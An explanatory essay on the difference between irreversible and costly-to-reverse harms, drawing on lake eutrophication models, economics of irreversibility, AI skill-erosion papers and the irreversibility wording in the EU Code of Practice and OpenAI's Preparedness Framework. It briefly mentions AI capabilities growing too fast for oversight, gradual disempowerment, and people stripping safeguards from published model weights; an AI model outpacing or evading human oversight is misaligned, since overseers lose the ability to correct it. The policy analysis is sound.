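# Irreversible and costly-to-reverse harms from AI: the difference and why it matters

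## What is the difference between irreversible and costly to reverse?

An irreversible harm cannot be undone, while a harm that is costly to reverse can be undone with a great deal of money, time or effort. People who warn about artificial intelligence often call a harm irreversible when their evidence shows only that it would be costly to reverse. They have said this about the fading of skills that people hand over to machines, dependence on the few companies that supply AI models, the spread of unreliable machine-made text through public information, and the entrenchment of particular values or rulers. The difference matters for policy because a government has less reason to give up a technology's benefits today if it can correct a mistake later with a tolerable amount of money, time or effort than if the mistake would be permanent.

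*The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of what happens to human capabilities when a society delegates them to AI, blurs the difference between irreversible and costly to reverse. Its title includes the phrase "irreversible dependency", but in the model, a society that delegates for a decade can still recover, though it would need centuries of sustained practice without AI. That makes the loss very costly to reverse. The paper then draws a parallel with *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that can live only inside its host and has irreversibly lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over 200 to 250 million years. A minister who read both passages would not know whether to plan for a very long recovery or for no recovery at all.

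In contrast, *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes a learner's faded skill as straightforward to restore in principle, by reinstating the practice that AI displaced. Both papers may be right, since this one is about a learner and the other is about a whole society, but the word "irreversible" doesn't indicate that difference.

### Four conditions under one word

In the strict sense, a harm is irreversible when no available action can restore the earlier state, or an adequate equivalent, at any cost or over any length of time. If the only print of a photograph burns and no negative survives, no amount of money can restore the picture. Calling a harm irreversible in this sense always rests on a judgement about what people can do, now or later. Extinction is the textbook example, but even there some technologists say they will be able to bring species back.

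With hysteresis, returning the cause to its old level does not restore the old state; someone has to push the cause further back or rebuild the state directly. Suppose people cut across a lawn whose grass survives fifty walkers a day but dies at a hundred. If the number reaches a hundred and then falls back to fifty, the lawn stays bare, because the soil is now hard and fifty walkers are enough to kill seedlings, though not mature turf. The gardener has to fence the path off for a season or lay new turf. Ecologists know the pattern best from lakes that stay murky after pollution has dropped. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models the same asymmetry in work. Experts take up AI once AI-assisted work earns more than expert work, but they cannot simply switch back when that advantage disappears, because they must first relearn the skills they have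 lost, and the cost of relearning grows with the time they spent using AI.

A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one supplier, tool or practice to another. For example, *In an AI-dominated world, schools must focus on real intelligence* (Stout, 2026) recounts how Sweden spent years putting screens into classrooms and is now taking them out, with a ban on mobile phones and a grant for buying textbooks. Buying the textbooks is a switching cost because schools pay for them once. High enough switching costs can produce lock-in, a state that persists because each actor would find it costly to leave without the others, or because those who would change it cannot. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines lock-in more strongly, as a past choice making the alternatives effectively inaccessible. But it reports that changing AI's infrastructure and supply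 chains becomes "challenging and costly", which is a switching cost, perhaps a very large one.

In a slow recovery, the earlier state returns, but only long after the cause is gone or rebuilding begins. A broken wrist heals this way, and losing the use of a hand for weeks may harm the patient more than paying the surgeon's fee. The reversal cost of a harm therefore has to include everything spent or lost in undoing it, including losses during recovery. A remedy that is cheap to start but takes forty years can have a higher total cost than an expensive one that works within a month.

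Slow recovery and hysteresis are easy to confuse because in both cases the cause can return to its old level and little improves for a long time. In principle, waiting tells them apart, because a slow system eventually recovers. The lawn with fifty walkers a day never does, so a gardener who mistakes it for a slow system will spend years waiting in vain.

One harm can show several of these at once. Stout gives falling reading scores as a reason for the Swedish reversal. If the screens did cause the fall, the textbooks are a switching cost, and scores will recover slowly as younger pupils move up through the school. Pupils who leave before then can still improve their reading as adults, but they can't get those school years back. Calling the whole harm reversible or irreversible would ignore at least one of these facts.

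Policy needs a category between strict irreversibility and mere expense. A harm is practically irreversible when reversal is possible but costs more than the harm itself, takes longer than the claim's stated time horizon, or has no actor both able and willing to do it. A harm that meets any of the three milder conditions can become practically irreversible.

### What a claim of irreversibility has to state

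A claim that a harm is irreversible can be tested only if the person making it specifies which earlier state would have to be restored, how closely, by whom, by what means, and by when.

It is not obvious what counts as the earlier state. After ten years of AI-assisted work, a doctor's skill could be compared with what it was before, or with what it would be by now had she never used the tool. Climate modellers faced the same choice when they asked whether removing carbon dioxide could reverse an "overshoot", a period in which emissions exceed the intended total before the excess is removed. Schwinger and colleagues compared the result with a simulated world that had the same cumulative emissions but no overshoot, rather than with the past. Their definition is among those collected in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr,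 Lenzi and colleagues, 2024).

The same definition shows how to decide how close a recovery must come to the original state. A feature of the climate counts as restored if its average after the overshoot lies within its natural range of variation. Without some such tolerance, every change would be irreversible, since nothing returns to precisely what it was. For a skill, the tolerance might be set by a pass mark or by the range of scores among practitioners who never used AI.

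Sensible people disagree about whether a change is irreversible mainly because they differ on who would have to reverse it. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that irreversibility is always relative to some party. They call a change irreversible for a party if it meets three conditions. Its effects can be expected to last for at least that party's lifetime. The party neither has nor can acquire the capacities and resources to undo them. And the change either destroys something that the party has reason to think has no substitute, or creates something that it has reason to think has no functional equivalent. Their example is a set of 99-year land leases that the Tanzanian government granted to foreign investors. The leases may be reversible for the country but not for a smallholder who farmed the land, since she will die before they expire. Pols and Romijn call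 such a change locally irreversible, and reserve "universally irreversible" for changes that humanity as a whole could not undo, such as the death of a language with its last speaker. Much disagreement over dependence on AI arises in the same way, since a small firm may be unable to leave a contract that a regulator could end.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, counts only natural processes as means of reversal. The glossary of its sixth assessment report defines a change as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that timescale. So the IPCC can call a change irreversible even if engineers could repair it. This convention is reasonable for glaciers, but it would mislead if applied to AI without comment, because almost every proposed remedy for AI harms, from retraining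 staff to changing suppliers, is a deliberate human action.

Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend solely on the time horizon, the period within which recovery must happen. The IPCC's fifth report compares the recovery time with the time the damage took to occur, while the sixth compares it with the timescale of interest. A harm that develops in ten years and heals in sixty is irreversible by the fifth report's comparison, because recovery takes much longer than the damage did, but reversible by the sixth's if the timescale of interest is a century. Horizons also vary widely between authors. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000.

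The sentence about centuries in *The enrichment paradox* does fairly well on this test. It specifies a party (a society), a means (practice without AI) and a period, but not how much of the old capability would count as recovery. One could make it refutable by claiming that a society that has delegated a capability for ten years could not restore it to its former level within fifty years by practice alone. A critic would then know what to look for, such as a quicker means than practice or a group of people who never gave up the skill.

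### An old confusion

The line between irreversible and costly to reverse was blurred long before the debate about AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, founded the economic theory of the subject using the example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. They defined an irreversible act as one that would be infinitely costly to reverse, then widened their concern to acts that are costly enough to reverse for the cost to matter. Their own example needed the wider version, because a felled redwood forest can grow back, but too slowly to matter to anyone deciding whether to fell it. They concluded that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should value the irreversible choice less because it destroys options. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is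 known option value.

Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) also describes decisions that reduce later choices "for a long time" rather than forever. *Irreversibility in Economics* (2009), a review of the field by Charles Perrings and William Brock, observes that many standard examples of irreversibility are merely slow to reverse relative to the decision-maker's time horizon.

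The economists had a reason not to separate strictly irreversible losses from those that are very costly to reverse. Call the cost of reversal *R* and the largest gain that anyone might later discover in reversing *G*. If *R* is greater than *G*, nobody will ever reverse the loss, so it makes no difference to today's choice whether *R* is twice *G* or infinite. But *R* and *G* can both change. A clean-up that costs 10 million and would bring at most 6 million is practically irreversible until an engineer finds a way to do it for 4 million. A strictly irreversible loss stays irreversible however prices change. It is therefore safe to treat the two as the same when making a single decision at a single moment, but not when predicting what later generations will be able to do.

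Environmental science inherited this loose usage and has kept it. Buhr and colleagues read 996 articles in full and found 91 in which irreversibility or reversibility was important to the argument. Of these, 74.7% gave no definition, although 27.5% contained warnings or signals of urgency. The definitions they found conflict with one another. The climate scientist Tim Lenton calls a change irreversible when recovery takes a larger change in the cause. This is hysteresis, and it allows for recovery. Rosier and colleagues also used "irreversible" for a weaker case, so they had to coin "permanently irreversible" for the stronger one.

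### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

The strictest definition of irreversibility doesn't help policymakers choose between options, because it applies to all of them. As Sunstein (2008) explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time runs in one direction, so every loss is in a sense irreversible. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Drilling for oil in Alaska uses up something for good, but so does delaying the drilling for five years, since people won't have the oil when they otherwise would have. The problem comes from describing the act very narrowly. A government can't undo the fact that it decided to build a highway on a piece of land in May, but it can reverse the change to the land by removing the highway. A claim of irreversibility therefore needs to name a state rather than an event.

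Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two complaints. The first is a loss of flexibility. An act taken in ignorance closes off choices that later knowledge might have shown to be better, so it is worth paying something to keep them open. He considers climate change the best example of this. The second is the loss of something unique, such as a species, which people do not value on the same scale as money or other goods. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both ideas to public health and medical practice.

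A replacement can resolve the first complaint, but no replacement can resolve the second. If a hospital's radiologists have lost the ability to read scans unaided, and the hospital can hire others who read them equally well, it regains its choices, and its patients have no reason to care that different people read their scans. An artificial watercourse may carry the same water as the wild river it replaces and please the same visitors, but someone who valued the river for its origins and history has still lost it. Pols and Romijn make the same point about a rebuilt Eiffel Tower. They also warn against confusing a substitute with compensation. A loaf of bread may compensate for the loss of a glass of water, but it is not a substitute, because it does not quench thirst.

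Under the strict definition, whether a harm is reversible depends heavily on what counts as an "adequate equivalent". Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what can be done is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. Two people can agree on every fact about a harm and still disagree about whether it is reversible, because one would accept a replacement that serves the same function and the other wants the original back.

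Neither complaint shows how bad a loss is. Sunstein points out that people trade off unique things against ordinary ones all the time, and nobody would pay an infinite sum to save a beach or a friendship. Some permanent losses, such as having a wisdom tooth removed, hardly matter and don't call for special precautions.

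## How can a harm outlast its cause?

Shallow lakes are a better-studied example than the lawn that stays bare after most of the walkers have gone. Fertiliser and sewage carry phosphorus into a lake, where it feeds algae. The water may stay clear for years and then suddenly turn green and murky. The lake can then stay murky even if farmers reduce the phosphorus to a level at which it used to be clear. One reason is that murky water keeps light from the plants on the lake bed, and when the plants die, the water fleas that eat algae disappear with them (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000, *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*). Heavy algae growth also makes the mud release stored phosphorus, which feeds more algae.

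### The lake equation

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, reduced all this to a model with one quantity that describes the lake and one that people control. Mäler and colleagues write it in a scaled form:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

The left side is the rate at which *x*, the phosphorus in the water, changes. The first term on the right, *a*, is the inflow from the surrounding land. The second term, *bx*, is the phosphorus lost when it flows out, sinks or ends up in other living things, and it grows in proportion to *x*. The last term is the phosphorus that comes back from the mud. It is tiny while the water is clear, rises steeply at moderate values of *x*, and levels off at 1.

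The units keep the equation short. *x* = 1 is the phosphorus level at which the mud releases half its maximum. Inflow is a fraction of that maximum, so *a* = 0.074 means that the land supplies 7.4% as much phosphorus as the mud could. The loss rate *b* is also relative to the mud's maximum release, so it is low in a lake that flushes slowly or whose mud can release a lot of phosphorus.

### Three kinds of lake

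A lake is at rest when its phosphorus inflow equals its net loss, so *a* = *bx* − *x*²/(1 + *x*²). The net loss, on the right side, is the phosphorus that leaves the water minus what the mud releases back into it. If the net loss always grows with *x*, each inflow has exactly one resting level. But if the net loss shrinks over some range as *x* grows, the lake can't settle in that range, because a little extra phosphorus reduces the net loss and still more builds up.

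Whether such a range exists depends on *b*. The slope of the net loss is *b* − 2*x*/(1 + *x*²)², where the second term is the slope of the recycling curve. That term is largest at *x* = 1/√3, or about 0.58, where it equals 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If *b* is above 0.65, the net loss always grows with *x*, and the lake is reversible because phosphorus falls along the same path it rose when the inflow is reduced.

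If *b* is below 0.65, the net loss rises to a peak, falls to a trough and rises again. A clear lake turns murky once the inflow exceeds the peak, because no clear resting level is left, and it clears again only once the inflow drops below the trough. If the trough is above zero, a deep enough cut in the inflow can clear the lake, and the lake is hysteretic.

The trough reaches zero when recycling alone can replace everything the water loses, so that *bx* = *x*²/(1 + *x*²) for some positive *x*. Dividing by *x* gives *b* = *x*/(1 + *x*²). The right side has a maximum of 0.5, at *x* = 1. So if *b* is 0.5 or less, a murky lake stays murky even with no inflow.

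| Loss rate *b* | Clear lake tips above | Murky lake clears below | Cut needed from the tipping inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | never tips | not applicable | not applicable |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | −0.053 | more than 100% |

In the lake with *b* = 0.52, phosphorus rises gradually to about 0.31 as the inflow increases to 0.074. A slightly larger inflow then raises it to about 1.44. When farmers reduce the inflow to 0.05, phosphorus falls only to 1.31, whereas it was 0.13 at the same inflow on the way up. It keeps falling slowly until the inflow reaches 0.020, and then the lake clears.

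The deep cut in inflow doesn't have to be permanent. In the case Mäler and colleagues work through, with *b* = 0.6, the best policy for the lake's users is an inflow of 0.1, only about 2% below the tipping point. If the lake tips, they have to reduce the inflow to about 0.09, but they can return to 0.1 once the water is clear. Reversing a hysteretic harm therefore takes a temporary over-correction, which may be expensive.

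The table also shows that lowering *b* by a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.45, turns a lake that needs a 12% cut into one that no cut can restore. An ecologist who estimated *b* at 0.52, give or take 10%, couldn't tell whether the lake was hysteretic or irreversible. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates for real lakes vary considerably. Some threshold models of skill loss apply the same mathematics to people, where there is far less evidence for estimating the equivalent of *b*.

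### Irreversible by what means?

Carpenter and colleagues define an irreversible lake as one that cannot recover through reductions in phosphorus input alone. Other measures may still work. Mäler and colleagues suggest releasing a certain type of fish, which would alter the lake's animal life and so change *b*.

Treating the mud can work too. Suppose *b* is 0.45, so no cut in inflow alone can clear the lake. If engineers reduce the mud's maximum release by a fifth, *b* rises to 0.56, because it measures losses relative to recycling. Cutting the inflow can then clear the lake, and it has to fall only to about 0.047 in the original units, 13% below the inflow that tipped the lake.

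People can also change the state directly. With *b* at 0.45 and no inflow, the lake has a murky resting level at *x* = 1.60 and a clear one at zero, with the dividing line between them at 0.63. If someone removes enough phosphorus from the water to get below that line, the level then falls to zero without further intervention. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, describe a flooded English gravel pit where a temporary reduction in the fish stock caused a lasting change from murky to clear water.

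"Irreversible" in the lake model thus means irreversible by one particular method. The word is still useful because other methods may be impractical. A chapter from the National Academies Press describes more than 25 ways of restoring or improving lakes, including dredging, but notes that cost limits the addition of chemicals to small and medium-sized lakes. Damage to a large lake that only chemicals could restore might therefore be irreversible in practice, even if damage to a pond with the same *b* was not.

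The conclusion about *b* below 0.5 also assumes that the mud never runs out of phosphorus. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey of this research, describes a larger model in which the phosphorus in the mud is a separate, slowly changing stock. Adding the equations for water and mud cancels the recycling, because the water gains whatever phosphorus the mud loses. The total then rises with inflow and falls as phosphorus flows out of the lake or new sediment buries it for good. With no inflow, the total can only shrink towards zero, so the lake must clear eventually, however slowly.

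### A stuck lake and a slow one

The simplest model of a slow lake has no recycling. Its equation is d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx*, so phosphorus settles at a single level, *a*/*b*. After a cut in inflow, the excess phosphorus shrinks by the same proportion each year. If that proportion is 1%, half of the excess remains after 69 years. Five years of monitoring would show the excess falling by only about 5%, a change that bad weather could easily hide.

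Lake Mendota in Wisconsin may be an extreme example of this kind of slow recovery. The soil in its watershed holds phosphorus from decades of fertiliser and manure, which will keep washing into the lake long after farmers stop adding more. Carpenter modelled the lake and concluded that the problem could last for centuries, according to UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005). He also found that the lake could still tip into a much worse state even if all new phosphorus stopped at once, so it may have both a slow recovery and a threshold.

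The equation shows why it is hard to tell by observation whether a lake is recovering slowly or stuck. Two murky lakes might both have *b* = 0.52 and start at *x* = 1.44. The authorities reduce the inflow to 0.018 in the first, just below the threshold, and to 0.021 in the second, just above it. After 20 units of the model's time, phosphorus has fallen to about 1.09 in the first lake and 1.12 in the second, a difference of less than 3%. Both declines are slowing, and a sensible observer would predict that neither lake will ever clear. The second does settle permanently near 1.03, but the first stays near that level for a long time, then falls faster, and is below 0.4 after about 145 units.

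The first lake lingers near its old murky resting level because that level has only just disappeared, and gains and losses there still almost balance. Ecologists call this a "ghost", a term explained in *Transient inconsistency between population density and fisheries yields without bycatch species extinction*. In a laboratory study of yeast, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, the experimenters likewise had to watch a population for longer to know whether it was stable if it was closer to its tipping point. A short study is therefore most likely to mislead in the cases where a little more effort would decide the outcome.

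As Meyers recounts in an entry for the Resilience Alliance, a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80% in 1973. In 1981 the water was still starved of oxygen because the mud was releasing phosphorus it had stored. Eight years without recovery would be expected whether the lake was trapped or was slowly using up the phosphorus in its mud.

Short studies can also make a temporary change look permanent. Scheffer and Carpenter cite Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands, where the water became clear after managers altered the fish stock. It stayed clear for six years, long enough to seem like a new stable state, and then began to turn murky again.

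### The experiment that separates them

A better test is to lower the cause to a chosen level, hold it there, and follow recovery from several different depths of loss. If the system has one resting state, every case eventually reaches it, though the worst-affected cases take longest. If it has two, the final state depends on how deep the loss was at the start. With *b* at 0.52 and the inflow held at 0.05, a lake that starts at *x* = 0.5 clears, while one that starts at 0.7 gets murkier until *x* reaches 1.31.

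The direction of change can be visible long before the outcome is. If a system recovers slowly but has only one resting state, any case worse than that state will improve, however gradually. If mildly affected cases improve while badly affected ones deteriorate under identical conditions, slow recovery can't be the whole explanation. A hospital could try this comparison with an AI tool by withdrawing it from doctors who had used it for one, three and ten years, then testing them repeatedly.

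The result also depends on the level at which the experimenter holds the cause. With *b* at 0.52 and no inflow, the lake clears from any starting point. An experiment that removed the inflow completely would show that cutting it can reverse the harm, but would miss the hysteresis that matters to a region able to cut its inflow only by half. *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model* addresses this by testing many levels. It simulates Lake Hinge in Denmark over sixty years at 75 phosphorus loads, each from a clear start and a murky start.

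Another method is to raise the cause slowly, lower it again, and see whether the system retraces its path. This test can mislead because, as Scheffer and Carpenter point out, any system will trace a loop if it responds too slowly to keep up with the changing cause. In *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, small experimental communities produced such a loop, but they moved through it continuously rather than jumping between two states.

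Few experiments have met a strict standard for showing that a system has more than one stable state. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviewed 35 experiments and required each state to last until every organism originally present had been replaced. Fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Of the other 21, 13 found more than one stable state and 8 found only one. Most of the positive results came from laboratories, where 10 of 12 conclusive experiments found alternative states, compared with 3 of 9 in the field. Schröder and colleagues suggest that disturbances in nature may prevent alternative states from forming, or that such states are harder to detect there. Either way, a threshold found in a laboratory is weak evidence for one in something as large and unsettled as a profession.

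Researchers disagree about whether even shallow lakes normally show hysteresis. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes had two states, averaging several years of data should leave two distinct groups, and nutrients alone should predict the amount of algae no better than before. But in the 99 lakes with five years of data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in a single year and 83% of it in the five-year averages, with no sign of two groups. This is strong evidence against hysteresis as the normal behaviour of shallow lakes. It is weaker evidence about any particular lake, because the study compared lakes with one another and did not raise and lower the phosphorus in each. Some lakes do recover readily. Researchers fertilised Lake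 226 in Ontario for several years, and *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* describes its chemistry and algae as back to their earlier state within a few years after the fertilising stopped.

Ecologists also disagree about what to assume when nobody has done the experiment. Schröder and colleagues think the scientist studying each system should have to prove that it has alternative states, since these are only one possibility among several. Scheffer and Carpenter doubt that the burden of proof should fall on that side. Ruling out a second state is very difficult, because someone would have to show that the system returns to the same state from every starting point. Wrongly assuming that there is no second state could also lead people to believe that they can easily reverse the effects of pollution.

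## What do people mean when they call an AI harm irreversible?

Nobody has run experiments like these on most AI harms, so the people who write rules for AI developers have had to describe damage that may or may not be permanent. They have mostly chosen words broad enough to cover both cases. The wording helps determine which dangers a company has to study and, in one case, how soon it has to report an accident.

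### Rules for AI developers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* is for the makers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to identify their models' "systemic risks", meaning dangers that come with the most powerful capabilities and could spread widely. An appendix lists six features that count towards treating a risk as systemic, and one is that the risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse".

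The drafters include changes that "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" and changes that are "permanently irreversible". The first phrase covers recoveries that are slow or take a great deal of effort or resources, and would also cover many cases of hysteresis. The second is the strict sense, though "permanently" would be redundant if "irreversible" reliably meant permanent.

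Grouping the two makes sense when a company is only listing risks to analyse, because leaving out a risk when nobody could prove the harm would be permanent might be disastrous, while studying a repairable harm unnecessarily wastes some effort. But the item doesn't require the company to record which of the two it has found, and the difference matters once the company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

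The word is more awkward in the rules on reporting accidents. According to the law firm BCLP, a company has two days to report that its model has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Under a strict reading, this deadline would almost never apply, because engineers can eventually repair a power grid or a water system. A company would also struggle to establish within two days that a disruption was permanent. The rule works only if "irreversible" means something like "unlikely to be repaired soon", but a company's lawyers could defend the strict reading. If the disruption had seriously harmed people's health or property, that reading might give the company 15 days to report it instead of two.

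The drafters recognise that some harms will remain after an incident is resolved. Under the chapter's glossary, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to deal with the related risks.

OpenAI uses the word "irremediable" instead of "irreversible". Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company measures most closely and what safeguards they require. A capability qualifies only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm is irremediable if it is inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". This is close to practical irreversibility, because a harm can count as irremediable even when a remedy exists, if nobody could realistically carry it out. OpenAI does not specify for whom a remedy has to be feasible, at what cost,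 or by when.

The "or" also means that a harm people feel immediately can qualify even if they can repair all of it. The test for "irremediable" is whether anyone can step in after the event to prevent the harm, not whether anyone can undo it. If a dangerous virus escaped, a good vaccine might prevent most of the deaths, so the outcome would be largely remediable even though nobody could bring back the people who died before the vaccine arrived.

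OpenAI tracks three areas under these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It describes the third as "potentially irremediable" because capabilities might grow too fast for its current methods of oversight. This claim is about people's ability to keep up, so it again concerns practical irreversibility.

The same revision dropped mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The fifth criterion may be part of the reason, since false beliefs usually spread over weeks or months, which gives others time to answer them. But people a model has persuaded might not want to be corrected. A harm is practically irreversible if the only people who could repair it don't want to, however easy the repair would be.

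OpenAI kept the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" in its own announcement, but The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* listed the criterion as "immediate or irreversible" dangers. Someone who read only the news article would think that OpenAI had adopted a much stricter test. The wording may change again, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the framework to classify the company's Astra model.

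Anthropic draws the line more clearly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants the models to treat unrecoverable situations as worse than bad but recoverable ones, separating two conditions that the EU code joins. This distinction suits an AI agent choosing its next step, because deleting a customer's database is a nuisance if the customer has a backup but may be a permanent loss otherwise. But "recoverable" needs a time horizon. A backup that takes a week to restore may be good enough for a bookshop, but not for a hospital that needs its patients' allergy records tonight.

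### Research papers

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a financial market in which investment firms choose between AI and human judgement. The AI systems make similar mistakes because they learn from similar data. Fund managers who rely on them gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves, and a manager who ignores the AI and does worse than others may lose her job. If this career pressure becomes strong enough, the market jumps from a mix of the two methods to nearly everyone using AI.

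One of the paper's results, titled "Irreversibility", is that the recovery point lies below the tipping point, so AI use has to fall below the level that ended the old market before that market returns. The gap between the two points is wider if skills fade faster or firms have relied on AI for longer. This is hysteresis, as in the lake with *b* = 0.52. "Irreversibility" would be the right word if the recovery point were below zero, as in the lake with *b* = 0.45, but the result doesn't establish that.

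Meng and Chen also give an equation for a manager's skill that allows for recovery. In simpler notation, it is

*p*(next year) = (1 − *f*) *p*(this year) + (1 − *d*) *g*

Here *p* is the precision of the manager's judgement, *f* is the share of it that she forgets each year, *d* is how much she relies on AI, from 0 (never) to 1 (completely), and *g* is what she would learn in a year without AI. A manager who never uses AI settles at a precision of *g*/*f*, where learning balances forgetting. Suppose she starts at that level, *f* is 5%, and she relies on AI completely for ten years. Her precision falls to 60% of its old level. If she then stops using AI, it rises to 76% after another ten years and comes within 5% of the old level 41 years after stopping. Her precision does recover, but so slowly that it may take longer than the rest of her career.

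Meng and Chen compare the change to a "one-way door", but they also predict that firms will return to human strategies after a crisis, though more slowly than they abandoned them. They examined 99.5 million holdings reported by American investment managers between 2013 and 2024 and found that large managers' portfolios had become somewhat more alike. This is evidence of how the market may have entered the state they describe, but it doesn't show whether the market could leave it.

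A deep but temporary cut in AI use, or retraining for the managers, could still restore the market after it has tipped, but a regulator who took the title literally might not try. Meng and Chen favour rules that preserve skills, which would also narrow the gap if introduced early enough.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) uses "irreversible" in a much weaker sense. In its model, a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or an AI system, after adding an allowance for errors, legal trouble and bad publicity. The paper's "Irreversibility of Automation" result is that once the AI is cheaper, the firm never goes back to using a person. This assumes that the person's cost stays the same, the AI's cost never rises, the firm's constraints don't change and switching costs are negligible.

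The conclusion is correct, but the firm it describes could go back to human workers and just has no reason to. Suppose a worker costs 100 a day and the AI costs 95. If the provider raises its price to 105, the firm will rehire the worker the next morning, because switching costs nothing. The model also has no hysteresis or slow recovery, because the worker keeps her skills while she is away. At most, one could call her job loss practically irreversible for her, because no employer wants to undo it while the AI is cheaper, but a tax or subsidy could change that within a day.

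Switching costs are one of the main reasons a real firm might be unable to go back, so assuming there are none removes much of the reason to call the change irreversible. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that "irreversibility is not absolute" and list changes that would bring the worker back, such as training or new regulation. Later in the paper, though, they summarise their results as showing that AI's transformation of organisations is "directional and irreversible", without mentioning those conditions. A manager who read only the summary might close a training programme that she would need if prices changed.

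Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, tries to define "irreversible" precisely enough for regulators to use. He proposes a threshold, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline, beyond which regulators should require safeguards in advance as well as repair afterwards. A harm crosses it by meeting three conditions: nobody can restore the affected system to functional equivalence with its earlier state, the harm damages trust or credibility across many decisions and settings, and it spreads through networks faster than anyone can contain or correct it.

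Duseja calls a harm "effectively irreversible" if such a restoration is "not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". This is practical irreversibility, and it is better specified than most uses of the word because it includes a standard of recovery and the idea of a deadline. But the definition does not set the deadline's length, so a minister facing an election in three years and an official planning pensions for the next fifty could apply it to the same harm and reach opposite answers.

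The other two conditions measure how far a harm reaches, which has little to do with whether it is permanent. If a chatbot's medical advice kills one person, the death is strictly irreversible but falls below the baseline because it is local. A false rumour that damages trust in hospitals across a country could cross the baseline even if it faded after twenty years. Correction that starts slowly can also catch up later. Duseja sorts harms this way because he wants to match each to a legal tool. He would handle local irreversible harms through strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault, and systemic ones through requirements on how companies design their products. He would leave job losses from automation to economic policy, whether or not they are reversible, because they happen when the technology works as intended.

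### Harms and acts that pass the strict test

Death is irreversible in the strict sense. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers both the death or grave injury of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. People can repair most of the economic damage. A court can compensate a dead person's family, but money does not replace the person. Human extinction is permanent for an additional reason, since nobody would be left to attempt a revival.

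In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over institutions that come to depend on AI. It is less obvious whether this would count as irreversible, because people would still be alive and might regain control.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves, is also strictly irreversible. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw the model or add safeguards at any time. Once it publishes them, other people can copy them and try to remove the safeguards, and deleting the original file doesn't delete the copies.

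Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the weights, and each has an independent 99% chance of deleting them on request. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if everyone complied, the company couldn't confirm it, and one remaining copy would be enough to make thousands more. Theft can have the same result, though perhaps not immediately, because the police could undo it by seizing the thief's disk before anyone copies it. The EU code lists vulnerability to theft and to the removal of safeguards among the possible sources of systemic risk.

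Nobody can restore the state in which only the company could run the model, but people may be able to reduce the harms that follow from losing it. For example, if someone publishes the password to a bank account, no one can make the readers forget it. The owner can still make the password useless by changing it, whereas a person whose genome is published cannot change their genome.

Published model weights can't be reliably recalled, but other measures may prevent much of the harm they could cause. If criminals use a model to find flaws in software, programmers can use the same model to find and fix them. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile vaccines. But these measures can fail, and they cost money for as long as the danger lasts. A model that could help a beginner make a virus this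 year will still be able to do so in twenty years, and any deaths it caused would also be irreversible.

An irreversible act also need not be harmful. Publishing a weak model's weights is as impossible to undo as publishing a dangerous model's. The benefits are hard to take away too, since a researcher with a copy can keep checking her results after the company that released it has closed. Irreversibility alone can't show whether a release is a mistake, but it does mean that the time to look for a mistake is before the release. A company that first offers the model through its own servers can learn how people misuse it and can still withdraw it.

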